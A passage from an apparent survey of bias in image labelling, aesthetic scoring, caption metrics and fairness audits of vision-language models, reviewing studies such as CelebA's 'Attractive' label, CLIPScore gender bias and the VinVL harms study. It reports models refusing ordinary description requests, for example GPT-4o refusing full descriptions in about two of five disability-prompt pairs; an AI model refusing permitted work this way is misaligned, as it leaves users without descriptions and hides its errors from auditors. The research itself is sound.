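The odds fell about 13 times as steeply for women as for men (95% confidence interval 6 to 28). The ageing bundle is also the only one of the seven in which men were more likely than women to get the label.

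Some of the smaller bundles show the same kind of difference. Relative to the youthful bundle, brown hair and bangs lowered the odds for women and raised them for men. "Pale Skin" was the only bundle in which both men and women got the label more often than in the youthful one, with 78% of the women and 50% of the men getting it. Park and He do not read this as proof of a preference for light skin, because "Pale Skin" isn't a validated measure of skin tone. That caution seems right, given how little people agree about "Pale Skin".

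#### What a model learns from the label

Park and He then trained a classifier to predict "Attractive" from the other attributes, and it was right 79% of the time. They also trained separate versions for men and women, and used a method called SHAP to measure how much each attribute raised or lowered each version's predictions.

"Smiling", "Wearing Lipstick" and "Oval Face" generally raised the prediction for women and lowered it for men. "Heavy Makeup" raised it for both. "Chubby" lowered it for women but had little effect or raised it slightly for men. A caption pipeline that learned from these labels could therefore penalise women but not men for their weight, even if nobody wrote a rule to do so.

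The regression and the SHAP analysis don't always give the same result. "Pale Skin" had a stronger positive effect for men in the regression, but for women in the SHAP analysis. The regression compares groups of pictures, while SHAP divides a model's prediction among its features, and neither isolates the effect of one feature on a labeller's decision.

Park and He also trained a classifier on the pictures themselves. Its accuracy was 92% for older men, the highest for any group, but its average precision was 0.40 for them and 0.95 for young women. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks faces with the label above those without it. Both the accuracy and the average precision for older men partly reflect how few of them have the label. Heat maps for the 64 highest-scoring faces in each group centred on the nose and mouth for young women and on the upper forehead for older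 men. Park and He treat the maps as exploratory because they show which areas of the face affect the classifier's score, but not which features it detects there.

#### How far to trust the result

The main weakness is the small number of women with ageing features. The pattern remained when the analysis was repeated without using "Male" to form the bundles, but only 255 of the 21,030 faces in the new ageing bundle had the female label. The terms in the regression also overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate. This is one reason the interval is so wide, from 6 to 28, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction.

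Women and men in the same bundle may also have different attributes. A woman could be in the ageing bundle because of glasses and a double chin, and a man because of a beard and a tie. The comparison therefore does not show that a labeller would judge two otherwise identical people differently. CelebA also contains about 20 pictures of each celebrity, so its images provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Photographers and editors choose which older actresses appear in the press and how they look, so some of the double standard may come from the pictures rather than the labellers.

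Explanatory attributes such as "Chubby" can also be subjective. Two people disagree about that label on 11% of faces, and a labeller who finds someone attractive may be less likely to label them chubby. If so, part of the link between the two labels would come from the labeller's general impression of the person rather than from body size.

Even with these limits, Park and He's results make it hard to use "Attractive" as a neutral feature. The label fails both tests, since people disagree about it and what they count as attractive seems to depend on gender. "Young" should be tested the same way, because a pipeline is more likely to keep it.

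### Who decides what the labels mean

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied the people who give labellers instructions, whereas most research on biased labels looks at the labellers' own opinions. They spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and carried out 24 interviews with labellers, managers and engineers. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 people, mainly young and from very poor neighbourhoods.

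Miceli and colleagues found that the labellers' own views mattered less than those of the people above them. The process starts when a client turns its needs into instructions. Managers pass the categories down, and the labellers apply them to the pictures. Most people involved treated the categories as given and the work as a technical matter, so they seldom asked whether a category made sense. The researchers describe this as an exercise of power, and they want datasets to come with a record of who decided what.

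The two companies aren't typical of all labelling work. The researchers chose firms with a traditional hierarchy because decisions would be easier to trace there, and because they expected power tensions to be clearer among vulnerable workers. Crowdworkers who never speak to a manager may have more room for personal opinion, as the Flickr30K captions suggest.

Still, the findings give auditors a reason not to treat a high kappa as proof that labels are objective. If a company trains its labellers to give the client's answers, they will agree with one another, and the kappa will mostly measure how well they follow instructions. That could explain how CelebA's "High Cheekbones" labels came to be consistent with each other and meaningless to outsiders, though the labelling company's instructions aren't public. To check how much agreement depends on instructions, an auditor can have people from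 outside the company label a random sample twice, first with only the name of the attribute and then with the client's written definition. If agreement rises sharply the second time, much of it comes from the definition, and the auditor should ask who wrote it.

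## Scoring images and captions by their features

Builders also use features to score photographs for beauty or technical quality, and to score captions when comparing captioning models. The claim to objectivity is strongest here, because anyone can recompute a weighted sum and get the same answer, which isn't true of a person's overall impression.

### Scoring a photograph by named attributes

In *From Concepts to Judgments*, Liu and Wagemans (2026) built a scorer that calculates its score as a sum of this kind. For ordinary photographs they used AADB, a dataset of 10,000 pictures, each rated overall and on 11 attributes such as interesting content, colour harmony and symmetry.

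The scorer learns each attribute from examples. For symmetry, Liu and Wagemans took the 100 photographs with the highest symmetry ratings and the 100 with the lowest. An image encoder turned each photograph into 1,024 numbers, and a simple classifier found the direction that best separates the two sets. A new photograph's position along that direction is its symmetry score. The overall score is then:

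overall score = constant + weight 1 × attribute 1 + weight 2 × attribute 2 + …

Liu and Wagemans fitted the weights so that these sums came as close as possible to the overall ratings in the dataset.

They also tested a hybrid version, which adds a correction computed directly from the 1,024 unnamed numbers. The table gives the rank correlation between each version and the human ratings. The correlation is 1 if the scorer ranks the pictures in the same order as people do, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

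| Dataset | Content | Named attributes only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AADB | photographs | 0.697 | 0.745 |
| PARA | photographs | 0.803 | 0.877 |
| LAPIS | artworks | 0.805 | 0.817 |
| BAID | artworks | 0.380 | 0.502 |

Named attributes alone do fairly well on three of the four datasets. But a plain regression on the 1,024 numbers, without any attributes, reached 0.740 on AADB, so the attributes make the score easier to explain but not much more accurate. The hybrid's correction to the attribute score can also be large. For one AADB photograph that people rated 0.80, the attributes gave 0.67 and the hybrid gave 0.79. An auditor of a hybrid scorer should check how much of each score comes from the unnamed part.

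Other recent scorers use attributes more loosely. *ArtiMuse* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses eight attributes defined with art experts, including composition, technical execution and originality. Two others are "Emotion & Viewer Response" and "Comprehensive Evaluation", and the latter is a verdict rather than a feature. For each of 10,000 images, experts wrote an analysis under each heading and gave one overall score. The model learned to write the analyses and to predict the score in separate training stages, so its score is not a sum of the eight attributes. A user who disagrees with its comments on composition can't work out how much they affected the score.

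In *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to rate sharpness, colour fidelity, noise and composition before rating overall quality. During training, the model earns a reward for ranking pictures as people do, both overall and on each attribute. The weights of these rewards are also learned and differ between datasets. Sharpness and noise get more weight for artificially damaged photographs, while composition and colour get more for AI-generated pictures.

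The average rank correlation over eight test sets was 0.798, compared with 0.779 for a version without attributes. That gain is hard to trust, because the paper gives two different averages, 0.836 and 0.814, for the same model on another correlation measure. Its check of the attribute scores is also weak, because it compares them with labels derived from the type of damage in each picture, and it is hard to see how those labels could show whether a photograph is well composed.

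### Who decides the weights

In an invented example, two photographs have scores out of 10 for composition, exposure and sharpness, and two editors weight the attributes differently.

| | Composition | Exposure | Sharpness | Weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Photo B | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

Editors can agree on all six attribute scores for two photographs and still rank them in opposite orders if they weight the attributes differently. For example, if photo A leads by 2 points on composition and photo B leads by 3 on exposure, A wins whenever the weight for composition is more than 1.5 times the weight for exposure. The photographs don't determine that ratio, so the editors have to choose it.

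The ranking also depends on the attribute scores. If someone gave photo A a 7 for composition instead of an 8, its total under the first set of weights would fall to 6.3, and B would rank higher.

Fitting the weights to people's ratings, as Liu and Wagemans did, reproduces the raters' taste. Interesting content has the largest weight on AADB, while composition has the largest on PARA, followed closely by light and colour. The two datasets have somewhat different lists of attributes, which may explain part of the difference.

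The artworks are a clearer case, because Liu and Wagemans used the same 33 styles and genres as attributes for both datasets. On LAPIS, flower paintings have the highest weight, Minimalism has the lowest, and the abstract genre is near the bottom. On BAID, whose scores come from votes in themed online contests, Abstract Expressionism has the highest weight. A gallery that used the LAPIS weights to choose submissions would put abstract painters at a disadvantage for no reason beyond the preferences of the people who rated LAPIS.

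### How well the scores match people

These correlations compare a scorer with one overall rating per picture, usually an average, and an average hides how much individuals differ. AVA, a dataset of about 250,000 photographs, is more useful because it keeps the spread of scores for each picture. People can disagree very widely about faces, as they did over CelebA's "Attractive" label.

Groups of raters differ too. When Cao and colleagues trained ArtiMuse only on AVA, which non-experts rated, its rank correlation was 0.827 on AVA and 0.395 on their own expert-rated images. *UniPercept* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that ArtiMuse trained on the expert ratings scored 0.614 on expert-rated images and 0.397 on AVA. Some of this drop comes from the pictures, since the expert set includes graphic design, calligraphy and AI-generated images. A correlation above 0.8 shows only that a scorer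 can predict one group's ratings of one kind of picture.

General vision-language models, which have no special training in scoring, varied widely. Averaged over four aesthetic datasets, the rank correlation was 0.431 for GPT-4o, 0.234 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.030 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. UniPercept, the specially trained model the paper introduces, reached 0.590, but ArtiMuse, which was also specially trained, averaged 0.398, below GPT-4o. Newer general models may do better. The ArtiMuse paper found that general models praise almost every picture, whatever its quality.

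UniPercept also scores how rich a picture's structure and texture are, using reference values that come from a formula. The developers list each picture's structural attributes, count them, and add up the counts with weights they chose. UniPercept reached 0.778 here, while GPT-4o was at about zero. This shows that UniPercept learned the formula, but not that people would find the high-scoring pictures richer.

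A scorer may also respond to something other than the feature it is supposed to rate. In *Mitigating Perception Bias* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Pan and colleagues asked the vision-language model mPLUG-Owl3 to rate the technical quality of pictures. It rated one set consistently higher than another, although people had rated the quality of both sets similarly. The sets showed different subjects, so the paper concludes that the model relied on the subject more than on clues such as blur.

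To correct this, the researchers made copies of each picture that showed the same subject but were badly damaged, for example by fog or blur. They then gave the model a damaged copy, told it the copy was of poor quality, and asked about the original. The rank correlation with human ratings rose on all five test datasets, from 0.672 to 0.838 on one and from 0.315 to 0.700 on another. Part of the improvement may come from having any picture to compare with. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that a "sharpness" score from a general model measures only sharpness. The auditor could apply the same blur to portraits of people from different groups and check whether the scores fall equally.

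### How caption metrics work

Caption metrics range from counting shared words to comparing a caption directly with the picture. Four of them cover the main approaches.

| Metric | What it compares the caption with | How |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | Reference captions | Counts shared runs of words, with more credit for rarer ones |
| SPICE | Reference captions | Breaks the captions into objects, attributes and relations, and compares those |
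| VIFIDEL | A list of objects in the picture | Measures how close the caption's words are in meaning to the object labels |
| CLIPScore | The picture itself | Uses CLIP to turn the picture and the caption into numbers, and measures how similar they are |

SPICE scores a caption by its features, but it checks them against human-written reference captions. If all five writers leave out a wheelchair, a caption that mentions it gets no credit for doing so.

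VIFIDEL scores a caption by comparing its words with the labels of objects in the image. It represents each label and each important word in the caption as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings are close together. For example, "dog" is closer to "puppy" than to "beach". The metric then matches the labels to the caption's words in the way that gives the smallest total distance. A smaller total distance gives a higher score.

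VIFIDEL works well for some comparisons. When people judged which of two machine-written captions was closer to a human description, VIFIDEL's scores matched their choices 68 to 69% of the time without using any reference captions, compared with 60% for CIDEr and 65% for SPICE with one reference each. But when one caption was written by a person and the other by a machine, VIFIDEL matched people's choices only 53% of the time with human-made object labels and 64% with labels from a detector, while CIDEr reached 85% with a single reference. Madhyastha and Wang acknowledge that a caption can get a high score by listing every object, and suggest measuring fluency separately.

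The score also depends on which objects someone chose to list. In one example, the caption is "a table full of people at the restaurant", and human captions help determine how important each object is. For the same image and caption, the score is 0.75 if the list contains only "person", 0.83 if it also contains "dining-table", and 0.70 if it contains all 15 labelled objects, including an umbrella and broccoli. The list also doesn't identify people's gender, because COCO's 80 categories include "person" but not "man" or "woman".

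*Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined 314 papers and counted 71 automatic metrics. The great majority of the papers relied on only five older metrics, including BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE, all of which correlated weakly with human ratings. A weighted combination of several metrics did better on five further datasets. As with photographs, though, fitting the weights requires choosing whose ratings to match.

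### Gender bias in a learned metric

In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested whether metrics can identify the caption with the right gender. They collected 92,049 images of people covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each image has two captions that differ only in gender, such as "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist". The labels describe perceived gender and allow only two options.

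For each profession, activity or object, the researchers calculated how often a metric gave the correct caption the higher score, separately for images of men and of women. They called the metric biased on that item if the two rates differed significantly. CLIPScore was biased on 55% of the items. It was much more accurate on images of women for "necklace" and "makeup artist", and on images of men for "miner" and "basketball".

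CIDEr, SPICE and the other reference-based metrics showed no bias in the test, but its design guaranteed this result. The reference caption always stated the right gender, so the correct caption always shared one more word with it than the incorrect caption did. Real reference captions, such as COCO's, are less reliable about gender.

Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the bias affects which captions score higher. They corrected the wrong gender words in captions from FIBER, a captioning model. CLIPScore gave the uncorrected caption the higher score in 53.7% of cases, so a developer who used it to choose between them would pick the uncorrected one more often than not.

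Developers also use metrics as rewards in training, which can pass a metric's bias on to the model. After Qiu and colleagues trained FIBER to raise its CLIPScore, its rate of gender errors rose from 6.3% to 6.8% on their images and from 1.4% to 1.6% on COCO, though the COCO difference could be due to chance. The effect is modest, but it came from a single round of training on their images, and it occurred even as the score the developer was tracking improved.

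One proposed remedy is to add CLIPScore and CIDEr together. The hybrid was not biased on any of the items, and its correlation with human judgements on another dataset was 0.54, compared with 0.51 for CLIPScore and 0.44 for CIDEr. When FIBER was trained with the hybrid as the reward, its error rate on COCO was 1.3%.

The hybrid works because a single wrong word lowers a CIDEr score sharply. In one example, the caption with the right gender scores 0.61 and the one with the wrong gender scores 0.33, a much bigger gap than CLIPScore usually gives. This sensitivity is a problem for the sample specification, which makes "person" the default. If the reference caption uses "woman", neither "person" nor "man" matches it, so CIDEr will penalize the neutral word about as much as the wrong one. A team that follows the specification would need to rewrite its reference captions before using CIDEr or the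 hybrid.

### Scores that change when the meaning doesn't

A good metric should give the same score before and after a change to a picture or caption if the caption still fits equally well. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* for five metrics that need no reference captions, including CLIPScore and a judge built on GPT-5. They made small changes to pictures or captions and had people check 480 pairs. In 97.3% of the pairs, a majority accepted both versions.

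Turning a picture upside down raised the scores by about 6 to 8%. Moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right changed them by 7 to 9%. When two captioning systems were nearly tied, with an average gap of 0.7%, moving the object reversed their order in about 36% of CLIPScore comparisons.

Changing a caption's wording also changed its score. The same picture of a bed, for example, could be captioned "African bed" or "American bed", though the picture supports neither adjective. Compared with a neutral caption, "African" lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while "American" and "European" raised it by about 1%. "Expensive" lowered it by about 6%, and "cheap" raised it by 2%. A metric that penalised every unsupported adjective would have lowered all of these scores by similar amounts. The GPT-5 judge's scores followed the same pattern with smaller differences, so replacing CLIPScore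 with a stronger model doesn't remove the problem.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest measuring how much each score moves when the picture or a cultural adjective in the caption changes, then subtracting a multiple of that amount. This roughly halved the effect of changes to the picture but reduced the effect of cultural adjectives by only about a third. Measuring these effects may be more useful to an auditor than correcting for them, because the tests need no human captions and can run on any metric. An auditor can swap "African" and "European" in the captions a developer plans to score and see whether the ranking of the systems changes.

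### Whose preferences a caption score reflects

Even a metric without these faults may measure the wrong thing for blind readers. Kapur and Kreiss found a bias in the popular reference-based metrics that may lead developers who rely on these metrics to choose the model that serves blind readers less well.

One possible cause of bias in captions is that each of COCO's caption writers decided alone which details to leave out. Scoring without these reference captions doesn't solve the problem. CLIPScore does this, but its only inputs are the picture and the caption, so its scores can't reflect whether the picture is on a dating site or in a news story, and blind readers want different details in each. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) calls for metrics centred on these users. Until such metrics exist, a team building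 captions for accessibility should have blind readers compare the systems' captions, at least before a release.

### When a feature score is the better tool

Scoring by named features is useful when people can agree on the features and have to make the same decision many times. For example, a photo library that rejects blurry images can apply the same rule to every upload, and a photographer who objects can dispute the weight given to sharpness instead of an editor's judgement. The score is much less useful for faces if one of its inputs is "Attractive", because changing the weights only changes how much the labeller's taste counts.

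The developer should publish the weights, say who chose them or whose ratings they were fitted to, and report any unnamed correction separately. It should also recalculate the ranking with other reasonable weights. If photo A beats photo B only when composition counts for more than 1.5 times as much as exposure, the developer should report a near tie instead of a winner.

Weighted sums handle serious faults poorly because a high score on one feature can offset a low score on another. A caption that names every object in a photograph but calls a person an animal could still get a good total. Under the sample specification, one such caption is therefore enough to fail a release, and a scoring system should apply that rule before adding up the scores.

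## Measuring how captions differ between groups

Metrics such as CIDEr average over all of a system's captions, so a system can score well while making most of its mistakes about one group. An auditor therefore has to compare error rates between groups. The choice of error rate can change the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction.

### Wrong words and neutral words

Suppose a system captions 1,000 images of women and 1,000 images of men, going by perceived labels.

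| Caption contains | Images of women | Images of men |
|---|---|---|
| The right gender word | 680 | 870 |
| The wrong gender word | 120 | 30 |
| Only a neutral word, such as "person" | 200 | 100 |

The error rate over all images is 12% for women and 3% for men, a gap of 9 percentage points. Among captions that contain a gender word, it is 15% for women (120 of 800) and 3.3% for men (30 of 900), a gap of nearly 12 points.

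The rate over all images is the chance that a person in a picture gets the wrong word. The rate over gendered captions is the chance that a gender word is wrong once the system uses one. Blind readers get the word without the picture, so they need to know how often each word is wrong. Here 12% of the captions with "man" are wrong (120 of 990), compared with 4% of those with "woman" (30 of 710). These figures depend on the mix of images. With half as many women, which is about the proportion in COCO, the same system would get 6.5% of the "man" captions and 8.1% of the "woman" captions wrong.

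The sample specification gives yet another result because it counts any gender word without a source as a fault, even a correct one. The fault rate is then 80% for women and 90% for men. An auditor should still report wrong gender words separately, because getting someone's gender wrong is the more serious fault.

Abstaining, which here means using a neutral word instead of a gender word, can also hide errors. If the developer replaced half of the gender words for women with "person" at random, the error rate over all images would halve to 6%, while the rate over gendered captions would stay at 15%. A confidence threshold can hide more errors because it removes the hardest cases. If it left 250 gendered captions for women, 8 of them wrong, the error rate for women would be 0.8% over all images and 3.2% over gendered captions, and neither would look worse than the rate for men. The difference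 would show only in the abstention rate, which is 75% for women and 10% for men, so readers would learn the gender of most men but few women.

An auditor should therefore publish all six counts in the table, not just a rate. The gap is also less certain when there are fewer images. The 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 2 points with 1,000 images per group, but this would rise to about 7 points with 100 per group, which is a problem for groups that appear rarely in the data.

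### People left out and people invented

A caption can also fail by leaving out someone who is in the picture or by mentioning someone who isn't. Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026), in *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias*, measured both errors with NOBODY-Bench, a benchmark of 1,613 images with about ten human captions each. Of these images, 664 contain no people. On those, 48.8% of the captions from 22 open vision-language models mentioned a person, compared with 12.5% of the human captions. The models usually made this error by describing a scene of objects as something a person was doing.

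This rate depends on the photographs. For 400 other photographs without people, an average of 13.1% of the models' captions mentioned a person. The prompt also asked for a "best guess" of what might be happening, which encourages inference, though the human writers got the same instruction.

The benchmark is designed to detect models that avoid mentioning people. It scores each caption by the share of human captions that make the same choice about whether to mention a person. If one of ten human captions mentions a person, a model's caption scores 0.1 if it also does and 0.9 if it doesn't. Madinei and colleagues calculate that a model that never mentioned people would score 87.5% on the images without people, higher than the 82.8% that human captions score against one another. On the images with people, it would score 6.9%.

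NOBODY-Bench does not compare groups, but an auditor could use its empty scenes for this. Any gender word in a caption for an empty kitchen or workshop is a guess, so the auditor can compare how often the invented person is a woman in kitchens and in workshops.

### Tracing a fault to its source

The most thorough attempt to measure harm in captions themselves is the 2022 study by Wang and colleagues. They tested VinVL, then the leading captioning system on COCO, on 17,360 image-caption pairs from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions. They compared four stages of information about each picture:

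1. Labels that people gave to the objects, attributes and relations in the picture. (Only COCO has these.)
2. Labels that VinVL's computer vision model produced.
3. Captions that people wrote.
4. Captions that VinVL wrote.

For COCO, they also used the perceived gender and skin tone labels that Zhao and colleagues collected. Comparing two stages narrows down where a fault arose.

| VinVL's captions show a fault when compared with | The fault came from |
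|---|---|
| Human labels | The human captions or VinVL as a whole |
| VinVL's own labels | The human captions or VinVL's text generator |
| Human captions | VinVL as a whole |

If VinVL's labels include a tie but its caption doesn't, the vision model found the tie and the omission happened later. An auditor can make the same comparison in an attribute-based pipeline, because its attribute list corresponds to the labels in stage 2.

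To compare captions with labels, Wang and colleagues broke down each caption as SPICE does, then matched each word to its most common meaning in WordNet, a database of word meanings. This sometimes gave the wrong meaning. The most common meaning of "controller" in WordNet is an accountant, and the method took "pop" in one caption to mean a father.

#### Stereotyping

The study uses four measures of stereotyping. One covers three kinds of wrong word: words for things no picture can show, such as a mood or an occupation; words more specific than the picture justifies; and words for things that are absent. At least one such word appeared in 65% of VinVL's captions for COCO and 79% of those for Conceptual Captions. Of the COCO cases, 68% involved something absent from the picture.

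Wang and colleagues stress that these figures are upper bounds, because most of the words have nothing to do with stereotypes and some aren't even wrong. The method treats "street" as more specific than "road", for instance. To find the likelier stereotypes, they calculate how much more often a word occurs with a group than it would by chance:

P(group and word) − P(group) × P(word)

If half of the pictures show women and 4% of captions contain "baby", we would expect 2% of all captions to be for pictures of women and contain "baby" by chance. If the real figure is 3%, the difference is 0.01, which is above the study's threshold of 0.005. However, a word that occurs in less than 0.5% of captions can never reach the threshold, even if all of those captions are about the same group. An auditor who is worried about a rare word like "gun" should therefore search for it directly.

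Another measure is whether captions correctly mention the objects in a picture. For each of the 500 most common types of object, the researchers tested whether the main person's gender or skin tone affected whether the caption mentioned it, controlling for the size and position of everything in the picture. They found differences for 23 types by gender and 20 by skin tone. VinVL's captions mentioned ties less often for women and dresses less often for men, though some of the dresses belonged to people in the background.

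About 25 of the 500 object types would show a difference by chance alone, so these lists suggest which objects to check but don't establish a difference for any particular one. The other two measures compare how often objects, attributes and relations occur with each group, and how that changes between the four stages.

#### Demeaning captions

The study also has four measures of demeaning language. One counts captions that contain a word from lists of demeaning terms. Because many words have several meanings, it gives a lower bound that counts only words whose every meaning is demeaning, an estimate that counts words whose most common meaning is demeaning, and an upper bound that counts words with at least one demeaning meaning. Another measure counts four known harms: calling Black men "boys", calling women "girls", calling Black people animals, and wrongly mentioning a weapon in a picture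 of a Black person. A third counts uses of "female" as a noun for a woman.

| Captions | Demeaning words: estimate (bounds) | Four known harms | "Female" as a noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, human | 58 (13 to 2,492) | 178 | 33 |
| COCO, VinVL | 0 (0 to 977) | 27 | 0 |
| Conceptual Captions, human | 37 (11 to 662) | | 9 |
| Conceptual Captions, VinVL | 28 (7 to 613) | 45 | |

The human captions contain 178 cases and VinVL's contain 27, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to VinVL's less varied language. But COCO has five human captions per picture, and VinVL wrote only one. If the human count covers all five, it comes to about 36 cases per set of captions, not far above VinVL's 27. Most of the cases were women described as "girls", perhaps because the data contain far more women than Black people.

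The remaining measure is whether captions leave people out. In COCO pictures where people fill more than a tenth of the frame, VinVL omitted darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The difference was 0.2 points in VinVL's labels and 0.03 in the human captions. None of these differences is statistically significant, though the paper suggests that the system may be making the problem worse.

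#### Why one number isn't enough

Wang and colleagues put their measures for the other three harms (denying people the chance to self-identify, reifying groups and erasing them) in an online supplement, because those measures resemble earlier ones for image tagging and object detection. The sample specification already provides a simple way to measure the first harm, by counting the captions that assign a gender or race without a source.

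They argue that "numbers never tell the full story" because each harm takes several forms and every measure depends on assumptions that sometimes fail. A count of zero demeaning words, for instance, has an upper bound of 977. The results also don't cover situations missing from the test pictures, and whether a word demeans someone depends on history and context that a word list can't capture. They also warn that a fix designed for one measure may not reduce the harm itself, so developers should check it with other measures.

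The study also mentions, but does not use, a measure of whether captions describe some groups in abstract terms ("they are emotional") and others in concrete terms ("they have tears in their eyes"). This measure would be especially useful for testing whether an attribute-based pipeline reduces subjective judgement, because supporters of such pipelines expect them to produce concrete descriptions.

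### Changing only the person

Paired tests use pictures that are nearly identical except for the person's apparent group, so they control for the scene more strictly than matched photographs can.

Suppose an auditor has 500 pairs of pictures of doctors, with a man in one picture and a woman in the other, and checks whether each caption mentions the stethoscope.

| | Woman's caption mentions it | Woman's caption doesn't |
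|---|---|---|
| Man's caption mentions it | 260 | 40 |
| Man's caption doesn't | 22 | 178 |

The system mentions the stethoscope for 300 men and 282 women. If these were 1,000 unrelated pictures, a gap that small could easily be chance. A paired test counts only the 62 pairs in which the system mentions the stethoscope for one person but not the other. Without a bias, these pairs should split about 31 to 31, give or take 8. The split of 40 to 22 is just outside that range, so the paired test detects a difference that the unpaired comparison would miss.

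Systems that choose words with some randomness can give different captions for the same picture. The auditor should caption each picture several times and check that the difference between groups is larger than the difference between repeats. With an attribute-based pipeline, comparing the attribute lists as well as the captions shows whether the difference began when the system listed the attributes or when it wrote the caption.

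#### Fifty scenes

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, used the image generator Midjourney to create 50 scenes, each in four versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. They then asked four open models questions that couldn't be answered from these 200 pictures, the PAIRS dataset, such as whether a person in hospital scrubs was a doctor or a nurse.

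All four models chose male-dominated occupations significantly more often for men than for women. Three of the four gave white people higher social status than Black people, and the difference was significant for two. Race made no significant difference when the models judged whether someone was, for example, a burglar or a homeowner, but this test had only ten scenes.

Longer texts about the same ten scenes gave a different result. The researchers asked the models for detailed descriptions, stories and first-person accounts, then looked for words that were much more common for one group. For a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used crime-related words for the Black man, three did for the white man, two for the Black woman and none for the white woman. One model, mPLUG-Owl, invented a gun when a Black person was holding a baseball bat or wearing a ski mask. But in the ski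 mask scene, miniGPT-4 described only the white man as a criminal.

An audit using only the multiple-choice questions would have missed these differences, so auditors of captioning systems should test the captions themselves. However, the study combined the text from all its prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from descriptions and how much from stories.

#### Millions of responses

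In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test with 171,000 generated images of people at work. The images in each set differ in two of three attributes: race, gender, and physical characteristics such as being obese, old or tattooed. Five open models produced over 57 million responses, and GPT-4o answered each prompt for a smaller sample.

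An automatic tool, Perspective, scored each response for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers subtracted the lowest score in each set from the highest. The table shows the range of these differences across the six models and the three pairings of characteristics.

| Prompt | Average gap | Gap that the worst 10% of sets exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the image | 0.05 to 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Five keywords for the person's characteristics | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.47 |

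The gaps are much smaller for plain descriptions, which are closest to what a captioning system writes. Even those gaps are partly noise, because the highest score in a set will exceed the lowest whenever the responses vary. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may also score some groups' descriptions as more toxic because of the words that name the group. They checked the results against 4,934 real photographs and again found that the models produced the most toxic text for Black people.

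In the sets that varied gender and physical characteristics, obese people accounted for 60 to 80% of the most toxic responses in the worst tenth of sets. Models also used fewer words associated with competence for obese and old people. GPT-4o had lower toxicity than the open models, but it refused the keywords prompt 4 to 6% of the time for obese people, about five times its rate for other groups. Howard and colleagues conclude that the refusals partly explain its lower scores. Counting only its answers would therefore make GPT-4o's treatment of obese people look better than it was.

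#### Objections to paired tests

Critics argue that race and gender can't be separated from the rest of a person's life, so changing only someone's race makes no sense. Howard and colleagues agree that this is true of people, but reply that their test changes a picture. That is a reasonable defence for captions, since a captioning system has only the picture. The image generator may still add stereotypes of its own, for example by dressing one group differently.

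Fraser and Kiritchenko ask whether texts about different people should be identical at all. They are unsure about stories, because ignoring race can also mean ignoring discrimination. For captions, the sample specification already settles this by letting only the words for skin tone change.

### Naming a disability in the prompt

For each of the 200 PAIRS images, *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026) asked 15 models to describe the person, then asked again "considering they may have" a disability from one of nine categories, giving 1,800 pairs of descriptions per model. A language model compared the two texts in each pair, without the picture, and marked new claims that the visible evidence did not support. In one example, a person working at a tidy desk was described as "withdrawn and tense" once the prompt mentioned mental health.

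The audit also recorded how often a model refused to give a full description after the prompt mentioned a disability. The last column below gives the rate of unsupported claims, recalculated over the pairs without a refusal. This rate is approximate because it assumes that no partial refusal contained an unsupported claim.

| Model | Refused, fully or partly | Unsupported claims, all pairs | Unsupported claims, remaining pairs |
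|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 34.8% | 42.8% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.3% | 45.1% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 40.9% | 41.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.2% | 94.3% | 94.5% |

Mistral Small and Claude Haiku have similar rates of unsupported claims over all pairs, but Mistral Small's rate is far higher when only answered pairs are counted. GPT-4o's rate stays under 5% even when its refusals are excluded, but it left users without a full description in two cases out of five.

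Outright stereotypes were rarer, appearing in about 10% of pairs for the worst models. The models also made the most unsupported claims about white men and kept closest to the facts for Black women. This contradicts the assumption that bias always means worse treatment of the less powerful group.

The audit's main weakness is that the pictures show no disability. The prompt suggests one and asks the model to consider it, which almost invites speculation. The results therefore show how models respond to a user's suggestion. Testing how they describe a visible wheelchair or white cane would require different pictures. The audit also lacks a control prompt with an unrelated suggestion, such as a hobby, to show how much any added detail changes a description.

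### Changing everything except the person

Most benchmarks for gender bias still use ordinary photographs, in which women and men appear in different settings. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) tested how much those settings affect the results. They first trained classifiers to predict the person's perceived gender from one kind of information at a time, using equal numbers of women and men so that chance accuracy was 50%. On the COCO benchmark, the classifiers were 76% accurate using a list of the objects in the picture, 61% using the picture with the person blacked out, and 51% using a measure of lighting.

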